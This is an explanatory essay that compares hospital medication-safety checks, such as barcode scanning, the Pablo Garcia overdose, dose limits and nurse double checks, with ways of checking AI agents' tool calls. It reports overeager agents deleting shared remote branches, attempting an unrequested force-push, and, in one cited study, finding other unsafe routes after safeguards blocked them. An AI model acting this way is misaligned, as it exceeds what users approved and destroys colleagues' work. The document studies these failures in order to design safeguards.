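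Results for timing are the least consistent. In Boston fewer doses were early or late, while on the Californian wards such errors rose from 2.7% to 4.5%. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, summarise four earlier reviews as finding that scanning may reduce wrong drugs, doses, patients and routes but has little effect on timing. This makes sense, because the scan happens when the nurse arrives with the drug, which is too late to prevent a delay.

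Measured error rates depend even more on how researchers count errors than on where they count them. One American hospital in Shah and colleagues' review relied on staff to report errors and recorded 2.89 per 10,000 doses before it introduced scanning. The observers in Boston found about 1,150 per 10,000, roughly 400 times as many. The hospitals and their definitions differed, but a gap this large must consist mainly of errors that staff didn't notice or report.

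Most of the favourable evidence comes from the United States, where hospitals usually supply each dose in its own labelled pack. In Britain and many other countries, nurses take most drugs from ordinary boxes and bottles in a ward storeroom. Patients may also bring their own medicines, which can have different barcodes because they come from other manufacturers. A barcode on a box of 28 tablets confirms the drug and the strength of each tablet, but it can't show whether the nurse took out one tablet or two.

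Tan, Bingham and Tong (2025) looked for studies in hospitals without single-dose packs and found only four. Two gave weak evidence and one gave moderate evidence that scanning reduces some types of error. The fourth gave weak evidence that it increases timing errors. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration* (Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2021) reports on a Dutch hospital that introduced single-dose packs and scanners together. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, but again it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to scanning and how much to the packs.

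Scanning probably prevents wrong drugs and wrong doses, at least where every dose has its own barcode. There is much less evidence that it prevents injuries. Mahmoud and colleagues designed a study to observe 1,200 doses at each of three NHS trusts and classify the scanner's warnings as real or false. This would help to show how often scanning interrupts a nurse who has made no mistake.

### Checking an agent's command against the computer

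A developer can write an agent's match check as ordinary program rules, which run in milliseconds and don't need a second model. It is harder to find something reliable to compare the tool call with. One possibility is the computer itself, since a program can look up which tools are installed and what a file currently contains.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this approach on shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The rules check whether the command is grammatical, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program accepts the options given (settings such as "include subfolders"). The rules take the valid options from each program's help text.

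The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth of them were valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi made the rest by introducing errors, in four groups of equal size: a program that doesn't exist, bad grammar, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. The rules caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Every wrongful rejection happened because the software had failed to extract a real option from the help text. Ignoring the most ambiguous type of option reduced wrongful rejections to 7.0%. Detection stayed the same, but it could not have fallen because the test contained no errors of that type.

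The first two rules never rejected a valid command, and they caught half of the errors. The share was half because Althoubi built the test so that exactly two of the four groups contained the errors these rules look for. The rules also matter less for safety than one might expect from that figure, because a program that doesn't exist can't delete anything, and the agent would have seen an error message anyway. Even a 7% false-block rate for the options rule is about 17 times the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for its classifier, so Althoubi suggests that this rule only warn the agent.

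The experiments on code edits are more useful, because a wrong edit can succeed without any error message. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but a colleague adds a line at the top before the edit is made. Every later line moves down by one, so the agent overwrites the wrong passage. In Althoubi's tests, edits by line number damaged 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that named a function modified the wrong one in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

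Edits that quoted the existing code never changed the wrong place, as long as the program required an exact match and rejected the edit when the passage occurred more than once. A line number can point to the wrong code after lines shift, just as a bed number can point to the wrong patient after someone changes beds. Quoted code still identifies the right passage after it moves, as a wristband does for a patient.

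Exact matching rejects many good edits, such as when someone has only changed the indentation. Althoubi therefore also tested a rule that accepts an approximate match if its similarity is at least 0.90 and beats the next-best match by at least 0.20. This rule produced one wrong edit in 8,320 trials. On files that had changed since the agent read them, it completed 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for looser matching. After a refusal, the agent can read the file again and retry, so a refusal usually does far less harm than a damaged file.

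The requirement to beat the next-best match could also help with "cancel my job". If two jobs have names about equally close to what the user said, a program can refuse to choose. But if the only close match is a colleague's job, the rule would allow the program to cancel it.

Althoubi's errors were artificial. The only output from a real agent was 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, all valid. The experiments therefore measured how well the rules detect certain mistakes, but not how often agents make them. The rules also never compare the action with the user's request, so a command to delete the wrong job passes all three shell rules if the job number is in the right format.

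### Checking an agent's plan and results

A program can also compare an agent's work with a plan. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes that an agent first write down the task's requirements, then the subtasks, then the individual steps. A separate checker would test the work at each level, and the agent could not overrule it. The idea comes from software engineering, where developers test single components, then the assembled system, and finally check whether the system does what the customer wanted.

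The pilot version used eleven simple program rules to test the plan before any step ran, and seven to test answers afterwards. A plan failed if, for example, it repeated a subtask or called for a tool that didn't exist. An answer failed if it was empty or of the wrong type, such as a place when the answer should have been a person. No rule compared an individual tool call with the plan just before the call ran. That didn't matter in the pilot, because its tools only searched for and read text, but an agent that could delete files might have deleted the wrong one while following an acceptable plan.

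Afoud and Wu ran a small language model 47 times on five questions that each required four linked lookups. Without checks, the agent answered in none of ten runs. With checks and no separate planning stage, it answered in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. Those ten runs covered each of the five questions twice, and the second attempt exactly matched the first, so the agent effectively answered four questions out of five.

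Even that difference may not come from the checks, because the version with checks also had a rule against repeating an identical search. The agent without checks often failed by repeating one search until it reached a limit, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that the rule alone could explain the improvement. When they added a planning stage, the agent answered only one question in ten.

In one failure from the planned version, the question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent for England. To identify the continent, the agent had to start from the birthplace of a man called Ignacio Esparza. It correctly found that he was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then looked for a navigator connected with the region and settled on the wrong man. The next step needed a region but received this man's name, and the agent ended up with Captain Cook.

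Every step passed its check because each answer was of the expected type and appeared in a text the agent had retrieved. The mistake was in how the steps fitted together, which the pilot had no rule for checking. An agent that deletes files could fail in the same way if it chose the wrong folder in its first step and then correctly deleted everything in it.

### A deletion checked against a list

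A closer equivalent of the barcode system compares each call with a list that the user has approved. Suppose Maria Reyes asks an agent to clear out her failed test runs on a shared cluster. Before the agent starts, an ordinary program looks up her jobs on the cluster and shows them to her. She ticks the two she wants cleared, and the program stores their job numbers where the agent can read but not change them.

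When the agent tries to delete a job, the program lets the call run only if the list has an entry for the same action, cluster and exact job number. It also queries the cluster again for the job's owner. The table shows one approved entry and two calls.

| | Approved entry | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete job | Delete job | Delete job |
| Cluster | Research 2 | Research 2 | Research 2 |
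| Job number | 48213 | 48213 | 48231 |
| Current owner | Reyes | Reyes | Khan |
| Result | | Runs | Stopped |

In the second call, the agent has swapped two digits, and the new number belongs to a colleague. A check for approximate matches might have accepted it. An exact comparison rejects it, and the agent can go back to the list for the right number.

The agent should not be able to add entries to the list, because it would then be checking its own guess, like a nurse who writes the order and then scans the drug against it. The list should hold job numbers, because two jobs can have the same name. A command such as "delete everything called test" must be expanded into individual jobs before the program compares it with the list. The program must make the comparison immediately before the deletion, in case something has changed since Maria ticked the boxes.

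There was no such list in Anthropic's incident when the agent tried to cancel a job. With this rule, the program would have blocked the deletion, and someone would have had to ask the user which job to cancel. Asking one question at the start of a task is also much less of a burden than prompting the user before every call. The main drawback is that lists are often incomplete. If Maria forgets to tick a third failed run, the program will block a deletion she would have approved.

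### What a match check misses

If Maria ticks the wrong job, the program will confirm that the agent is deleting exactly what she approved. The hospital scanner that accepted an order for 100 units of insulin instead of 10 had the same limitation.

The agent may also reach the same result in another way. A rule that covers only the "delete job" tool won't prevent the agent from using a shell command to stop the job or erase its files. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled transactions for customers, in which checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is only one study, and other agents may behave differently, but it is a good reason to attach a rule to the thing that needs protection, such as the cluster's permission to end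 a job, as well as to a particular tool.

Many instructions can't be turned into a list of targets. "Offer unhappy customers a fair refund", for example, has no field that a program can compare with a payment. A developer could ask a language model to translate the instruction into precise rules, but on one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations kept the original meaning. The program would enforce the faulty rules as strictly as the correct ones. Where a task allows it, having the user pick the exact targets avoids this problem because no model has to translate the instruction.

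## Checking that the instruction itself is right

In 2013, a hospital with electronic ordering, pharmacist review and barcode scanning gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The scanner was working correctly but didn't catch the error, because the order itself was wrong.

### The overdose of Pablo Garcia

The boy, Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and had come to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine there, reconstructed the case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. The blog Isegoria reproduces his account of the order.

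Garcia regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic. He weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for children under 40 kg. The admitting doctor therefore ordered 5 mg per kilogram, and the computer calculated the dose:

5 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 193 mg

The standard tablet counts as 160 mg, 17% less than the ordered dose. Another policy barred the pharmacist from approving an order if rounding it to an available tablet changed the dose by more than 5%, so he texted the doctor and asked her to reorder 160 mg.

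She reopened the order and typed "160". The dose box accepted either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram, and for children under 40 kg the hospital had set it to start in milligrams per kilogram. She had therefore ordered

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

or about 38½ tablets. Wachter points out that the hospital could have left the unit blank so that doctors had to choose one each time, but few systems do this because it adds so many clicks.

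The software warned the doctor of an overdose, but she assumed the warning was another meaningless one and clicked past it (Wachter, quoted in EyeWorld, 2017). Colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts (PSNet, *Alert Fatigue*, 2019). The order went back to the pharmacist, who approved it. The hospital's investigation found that the pharmacy was too busy and prone to distractions, and that staff had alert fatigue, according to a surgeon's commentary on the case (Skeptical Scalpel, *The downsides of automating health care*, 2015).

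A $7 million robot then collected the tablets and sealed them in barcoded packages. In an interview quoted on technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type, the pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. The robot packed exactly what the order specified.

The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and had previously given Septra only as a liquid or into a vein. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first package, and it matched the order. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

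### Where someone could have caught it

| Step | Check | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor signs the order | The authority check passes, since she is entitled to prescribe. The software's instruction check produces a warning, which she dismisses. | A unit box with no default, or a limit she could not dismiss |
| The pharmacist reviews it | Instruction check, wrongly passed | Comparing the new order with his own text message, which gave the dose as 160 mg |
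| The robot packs it | Match only: the robot follows the order | A person handling the tablets, or a maximum number of tablets per dose |
| The nurse doubts the dose | Instruction check, begun but not finished | A call to the doctor or pharmacist, or a look at Garcia's usual dose |
| The nurse scans the package | Match check, correctly passed | Nothing at this step, because the tablets did match the order |

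The nurse wanted to know whether the dose was sensible. The scan could only show that the tablets matched the order, but she took the match to mean that the dose was sensible. Wachter thinks people defer to computers because computers are usually right, and Carr adds that a sealed, barcoded package made the dose look official.

Skeptical Scalpel believes a pharmacist counting out the tablets by hand would probably have questioned them. That seems likely, but paper ordering also produced plenty of errors, and Wachter still thinks computers make care safer on balance.

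Mistakes in entering a dose are common, though few are this large. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) counted the orders that clinicians at one large American health system cancelled within half an hour and then re-entered. Among 5.46 million medication orders in 2018, clinicians re-entered 20,153 with a different dose (about 1 in 270) and 5,764 for a different patient. Some of the dose changes were probably changes of mind, but the count leaves out every wrong dose that the prescriber never noticed.

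### Limits on what is plausible

A plausibility limit flags a value far outside the normal range, even if the value matches the instruction. It works without knowledge of what the doctor meant. A limit of four Septra tablets per dose, for example, would have stopped Garcia's order however the mistake arose.

Many hospitals have such limits in their infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. When a nurse programs the pump, its software compares the dose with the hospital's limits for that drug. The nurse can override a soft limit, but a hard limit forces her to cancel. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 370,000 infusion starts over three years in a Cincinnati unit for newborn babies. The hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose. Another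 2,093 times, nurses cancelled or reprogrammed an infusion after a warning that it exceeded a soft limit.

Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the hard stops individually and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, the nurse had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing quickly before connecting it. If so, a quarter of the reviewed stops interrupted someone who wasn't making a dosing mistake, though 160 stops in three years is a light burden. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the real errors a nurse would have noticed without the pump.

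Dose limits are much worse at detecting moderate errors than large ones. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes tests in which researchers set soft limits for newborns at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. Every tenfold error triggered a warning, but only 73% of all the twofold, fivefold and tenfold errors did. A baby who needs a low dose can receive twice that amount and still be within the drug's usual range.

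In the earlier heparin example, where a doctor enters 176 pounds as 176 kilograms, a limit on the dose per kilogram would miss the error because the computer would use the same wrong weight to calculate the dose and to check it. To catch the mistake, it would have to compare the weight with something else, such as the patient's weight at the last visit.

The researchers used only soft limits because a baby in intensive care occasionally needs more than the usual maximum. But people often dismiss warnings. *Analysis Of Electronic Medication Orders With Large Overdoses* (Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers at a children's hospital acted on only 4–10% of dose warnings, and on a smaller share when the overdose was larger.

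A developer can set similar limits on the size of a payment, the number of people who receive a message or the number of files an agent deletes at once. These limits need no language model, and the limit on deletions would stop an agent that misread "delete the test data" as "delete all the data". Limits would not stop an agent from cancelling the wrong job when told to "cancel my job", because cancelling one job is normal.

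### Restating the target and the effect

Another remedy is to make the person confirm what is about to happen. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes pediatric prescribing software that requires a doctor to retype an out-of-range dose before the order can proceed. Its designers wanted something more active than clicking "OK". Retyping should catch an extra zero, but it probably wouldn't have helped Garcia, since his doctor would have typed "160" both times. She needed to see the effect of the order in a form she hadn't entered herself, such as "38½ tablets".

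The evidence on restating the target is better. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age, and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering. Compared with a control group that did neither, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 16% lower in the group that clicked and 40% lower in the group that typed.

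According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the trial counted an order as an error if the clinician cancelled it within ten minutes and then placed it for another patient within the next ten. In telephone interviews, clinicians confirmed that 76% of these were real errors. The measure misses errors that nobody noticed, so the trial doesn't establish how many wrong-patient orders reached a patient. Still, random assignment makes the trial much stronger evidence than most before-and-after studies of hospital software.

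The typing added 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of five New York emergency departments where doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and each prevented error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. That works out to only about three seconds per order, but the delays add up because the check prevented just one error per 1,667 orders.

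Some ways of making the target clearer take no extra time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph, although patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. Columbia University describes a newborn unit that replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names that included the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", after which the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. A computing cluster could likewise require distinctive job names, so that an agent looking for the closest name is less likely to find a colleague's job.

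An ordinary program should write the restatement from the tool call, because an agent's own description may repeat its misunderstanding. "Delete old branches?" gives the user very little to check, whereas "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, 6 of them created by other people?" gives the target and the effect. It is reasonable to have the user spend a few seconds typing a database's name before an agent deletes it, but requiring this kind of step before every file edit would be intolerable.

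### When a checker reads too much into an approval

Garcia's order was precise but wrong. People more often give agents vague instructions, and a checker can treat these as permission for almost any related action.

In an incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, kept either locally on a programmer's own computer or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic designed its classifier to block this, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

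The classifier makes similar mistakes. It missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having approved the action. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or a set of code changes proposed for colleagues to review), and the agent tried a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared history of the code. Tidying a pull request sometimes involves a force-push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action too.

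A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is only about nine misses, so if those are the ones Anthropic examined, "most" could mean as few as five. But the finding matters for designers because better detection of danger wouldn't fix these cases. The nurse in San Francisco also noticed something was odd, then accepted evidence that seemed to settle the matter.

However, the two failures need different remedies. The doctor's order did cover 38½ tablets, so someone had to question an order whose wording was clear. "Clean up the PR" didn't clearly cover a force-push, so the classifier only had to interpret the words more strictly. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to achieve this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. An approved list of exact targets, like the one for Maria Reyes's jobs, avoids some of the problem because no model has to judge what a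 permission covers.

### Whether agents ask

Without special training, agents often don't ask when they are unsure what the user means. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, reviews earlier research on this problem. One study of ten language models found that they asked too few questions, and that this got worse as conversations grew longer. In another, agents tended to invent missing details of a tool call instead of asking for them.

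Telling a model to ask when necessary isn't enough, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. In their experiments, models that received only written instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. Li and colleagues therefore train models with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply helps:

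value of a question = log P(correct answer | request and reply) − log P(correct answer | request alone)

A separate, fixed model estimates both probabilities. The question gets a high reward if the reply makes the correct answer much more likely, and zero if the reply adds nothing. The other reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model also learns when to answer directly.

Trained agents can ask for clarification fairly reliably, at least in tests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a method whose agent asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. That was the best result among the methods compared, but the agent still answered about one vague instruction in seven without asking. Other methods asked at similar rates to one another but differed considerably in accuracy, so a developer who measures only how often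 an agent asks may reward pointless questions. AgentAbstain guards against this by pairing tasks where the agent should hold back with versions where it should act.

It is less clear how much the questions help. *LHAW* (2026) takes long tasks with full instructions, removes some of that information, and gives the agent a tool for asking the user. It measures how often the agent asks and how much its performance improves per question. It also varies how much of a burden the agent believes a question to be. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in this and similar work, missing information makes agents perform worse, questions recover part of the loss, and models differ widely in how they ask.

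*Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 700 software tasks with incomplete instructions to find out which kinds of missing information affect success and which questions users can answer. It found that extra questions can waste the user's time without improving the result, because irrelevant material in the replies offsets the benefit of the useful information.

These results may make the agents look better than they would in practice. In LHAW, the tool that answers the agent's questions can see the original, complete instructions, and Asking What Matters uses a simulated user. A real user may be asleep, may not know the answer or may reply "yes, go ahead" without reading the question. Both studies also measure task success, which is only loosely related to the harm a question prevents, so a question that saves a colleague's work might not improve the agent's score.

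### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that questions its instructions can be slow. If it stops at midnight to ask which folder the user meant, the user may find in the morning that nothing has happened. It can also seem presumptuous, because users often have good reasons that they haven't explained. Some of the models in Li and colleagues' study asked about every request, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

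The usual reply is that an agent needs to ask only when the possible readings of an instruction would have different consequences. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability q, a wrong guess loses L, and a question costs c and settles the matter. Asking is better when

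p·L > c

where p is now the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and c is the cost of asking. The table uses invented figures, with a question that takes one minute of the user's time at $60 an hour, so c is $1.

| Request | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss without asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy up this file" | 20% | $2 | $0.40 | No |
| "Cancel my job", with two similar jobs | 10% | $500 | $50 | Yes |
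| "Clean up old branches", by deleting shared ones | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | Yes |

The agent is least sure about tidying the file, yet that is the only case where it should proceed without asking. In the last row, asking would still be worthwhile even if the chance of a wrong guess were only 1 in 10,000. A developer can therefore require the agent to ask before deleting any shared branch that the instruction doesn't name, however confident the agent is.

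Often the agent can avoid asking the user. It could look up who created each branch, when it last changed and whether the main code already includes its contents. These lookups take seconds and don't involve the user, but they can't show what the user meant, and the agent may read hostile text while doing them. The agent could also delete only the local branches whose contents are safely stored elsewhere, and tell the user that the remote ones are still there. If the user wanted those deleted too, they can say so in one more message.

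When an agent has to ask a question, the wording affects how presumptuous it seems. "Are you sure?" questions the user's judgement without giving her any new information. If the agent instead asks, "This will also delete six branches that belong to Khan. Should I leave those?", she learns something she may not have known, and the decision is still hers.

The reply about differing readings fails in Garcia's case, though, because his order had only one reading. An agent that asked only about ambiguous instructions would have given him all 38½ tablets. When an instruction is precise, the reason to ask has to come from what carrying it out would do. If a user tells an agent to refund $6,176 to a customer, the agent can look up the original payment. If the customer paid $160, the agent should ask before it sends the money.

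## Adding a second checker

The nurse who gave Pablo Garcia 38½ tablets had thought of asking a colleague first. Hospitals require that step for many drugs because they expect a second person to notice what the first one missed. Developers who have a second model review an agent's tool calls expect much the same. But a second checker adds little if both checkers tend to make the same mistakes, or if each one checks less carefully because the other is there.

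### Early studies of double checks

The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies that measured how well double checks worked or how often staff did them. The reviewers rated only three as good. One of these linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one only measured whether staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that two checkers prevent more errors than one.

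Two of the weaker studies were randomised trials in hospitals, and both had trouble counting errors. On Australian wards for elderly patients, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, but these figures came from charts and staff reports, which miss most errors. In an American trial of 5,238 insulin injections, double checks seemed to lower the odds of an error by 28%, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. Nurses in the double-check group also reported their own errors, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group, which probably made double checks look better than they were.

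*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) avoided the counting problem by planting two errors. The trial randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use either a single check or a double check while caring for a simulated patient. The planted errors were a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

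| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

These differences are large but imprecise, because the trial was small. Only two pairs caught the wrong dose with a single check, and seven did with a double check. The odds ratio was 5.0 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 27.74), where 1 would mean no difference. For the wrong vial, the interval was 1.0 to 408.5. The groups also gave different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin, for which hospital policy required a second nurse, and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may take more care with insulin.

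A second checker can also make things worse. In some of the double-check pairs, the first nurse voiced a doubt and the second wrongly reassured her or rushed her.

ISMP and the reviewers interpret these studies differently. According to ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, all seven studies that compared single and double checks found fewer errors with double checks. That count is generous to double checks, because in one of the seven studies, which covered 12 rural American hospitals, nine of the ten errors made under double checks reached the patient, compared with 16 of 23 under single checks.

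*What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) offers a good explanation for why Douglass's nurses caught the wrong vial much more easily than the wrong dose. A nurse can catch a wrong vial by comparing the label with the order, which is a match check, but to catch a wrong dose she has to know what a sensible dose would be. Pfeiffer and colleagues call this a plausibility review, and it is a kind of instruction check. They suspect that people can't easily switch from one to the other. In an earlier simulation, adding a question to a checklist to prompt critical thinking didn't help nurses catch more errors in clinical decisions. Pfeiffer and colleagues would therefore do the plausibility review at another time and in a quiet place.

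Garcia's tablets matched his order, so a second nurse could have helped him only with a plausibility review.

### What nurses did on the wards in Sydney

In 2021, a team led by Westbrook, who now wants to end mandatory double checks, published a much larger study of ordinary practice. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

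Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs. Each nurse was supposed to check the order, the calculation and the prepared drug separately, without telling the other what to expect. The policy included detailed instructions and a flow chart, but the nurses nearly always did a primed double check, in which the second nurse hears part of the answer first. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

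| | Double check mandatory | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

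The error rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the order, the preparation instructions or hospital policy, except for timing errors. Most of the errors were minor. Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* rates 11–13% of them as potentially moderate to serious.

Where the hospital required double checks, the study detected no benefit. The potential severity of errors did not differ significantly either. But a modest benefit remains possible, since the interval extends to 35% lower odds of an error and only 231 doses went without a complete double check. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses did so few of them.

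Each double check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 checks, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for her. The researchers estimated that double checks across the hospital took 133 nurse-hours a day and cost A$2.7 million a year.

One reason nurses don't follow the policy may be that many staff do not regard independence as the point of a double check. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, while three quarters preferred to check together. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists more practical obstacles, including interruptions, crowded rooms, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

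### Why optional checks went with fewer errors

When double checks were optional, nurses did them for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had fewer errors. Most of the difference was in wrong-dose errors, with 17.3 per 100 doses that were double-checked and 29.0 per 100 that weren't. All but seven of the 416 optional checks were also primed, so priming can't explain why the mandatory checks failed and the optional ones did better.

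One possible explanation is that nurses ask for help when something worries them, so the second nurse examines that concern instead of performing a routine check. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation.

Selection is another possible explanation. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they were not multitasking, and they may have made fewer mistakes then anyway. A careful nurse may also both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but nobody can measure everything that leads a nurse to ask.

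Selection could also work in the opposite direction. If nurses asked for a second check mainly on difficult doses, those doses would have had more errors than average without the second nurse, and the odds ratio would understate her benefit. Only a trial that assigns checks at random can separate these effects.

### A trial that enforced independence

Westbrook's team published such a trial in March 2026, though in a simulated ward. The researchers observed 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in 41 pairs for two hours each. Every pair prepared some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a planted error.

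Nurses detected 77.7% of errors with independent double checks and 66.3% with single checks. After adjustment, double checks raised the detection rate by 11%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 21%. So a second nurse helps when researchers make sure that she checks independently. She caught about a third of the errors that single checks missed.

Double checks helped only the experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73.0% of errors with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Somewhat surprisingly, with single checks the less experienced nurses detected a larger share of errors than the experienced nurses did. They may have left training more recently or followed the procedure more closely, but we can't tell from the trial.

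The researchers also found social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task or do it less well. They compared each nurse's performance when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone.

The nurses in the simulation probably caught a larger share of errors than they would on a normal shift, because they knew that researchers were watching and an error in every second dose soon gave them reason to expect mistakes. The double checks took about five minutes longer per set of drugs, and nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

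### How much two checkers could catch

If one checker catches a share *a* of errors, and a second, equally good checker misses errors entirely independently of the first, then both miss (1 − *a*)² of them. Together they catch

1 − (1 − *a*)²

In the trial, a single nurse missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' checks were fully independent, both would miss 11.4% of errors (0.337 × 0.337), and at least one would catch the other 88.6%.

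| | Single check | Two checks if fully independent | Double check as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Overall, the pairs gained 11.4 of a possible 22.3 percentage points, or about half. The experienced nurses gained more than four fifths of what was possible, and the early-career nurses gained nothing.

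The middle column is illustrative, because even two nurses who never speak to each other won't miss errors independently if some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the planted errors were easy and half were hard, and one nurse catches 95% of the easy ones and 37.6% of the hard ones. Her average is still 66.3%. A second nurse with the same abilities would raise those rates to 99.75% and 61.1%, for an average of 80.4%. That is not far above the observed 77.7%, even with no loafing. The formula also assumes that both nurses are equally good.

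For the early-career nurses, loafing probably explains only part of the shortfall. If a nurse catches 73.0% of errors alone, and that is 26% more than she catches as first checker, then she catches about 58% as first checker. Two independent checkers who each catch 58% would together catch 82%, but pairs in the trial caught only 67.0%. Either the second checkers did worse than the first, or both nurses tended to miss the same errors.

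Laboratory studies suggest that loafing depends on what the second person sees. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on breast cancer screening. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in teams of two, one after the other. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but Cymek found no sign of loafing when the marks were hidden. In both experiments, the teams still found more targets than people working alone, although the teams with hidden marks also raised more false alarms.

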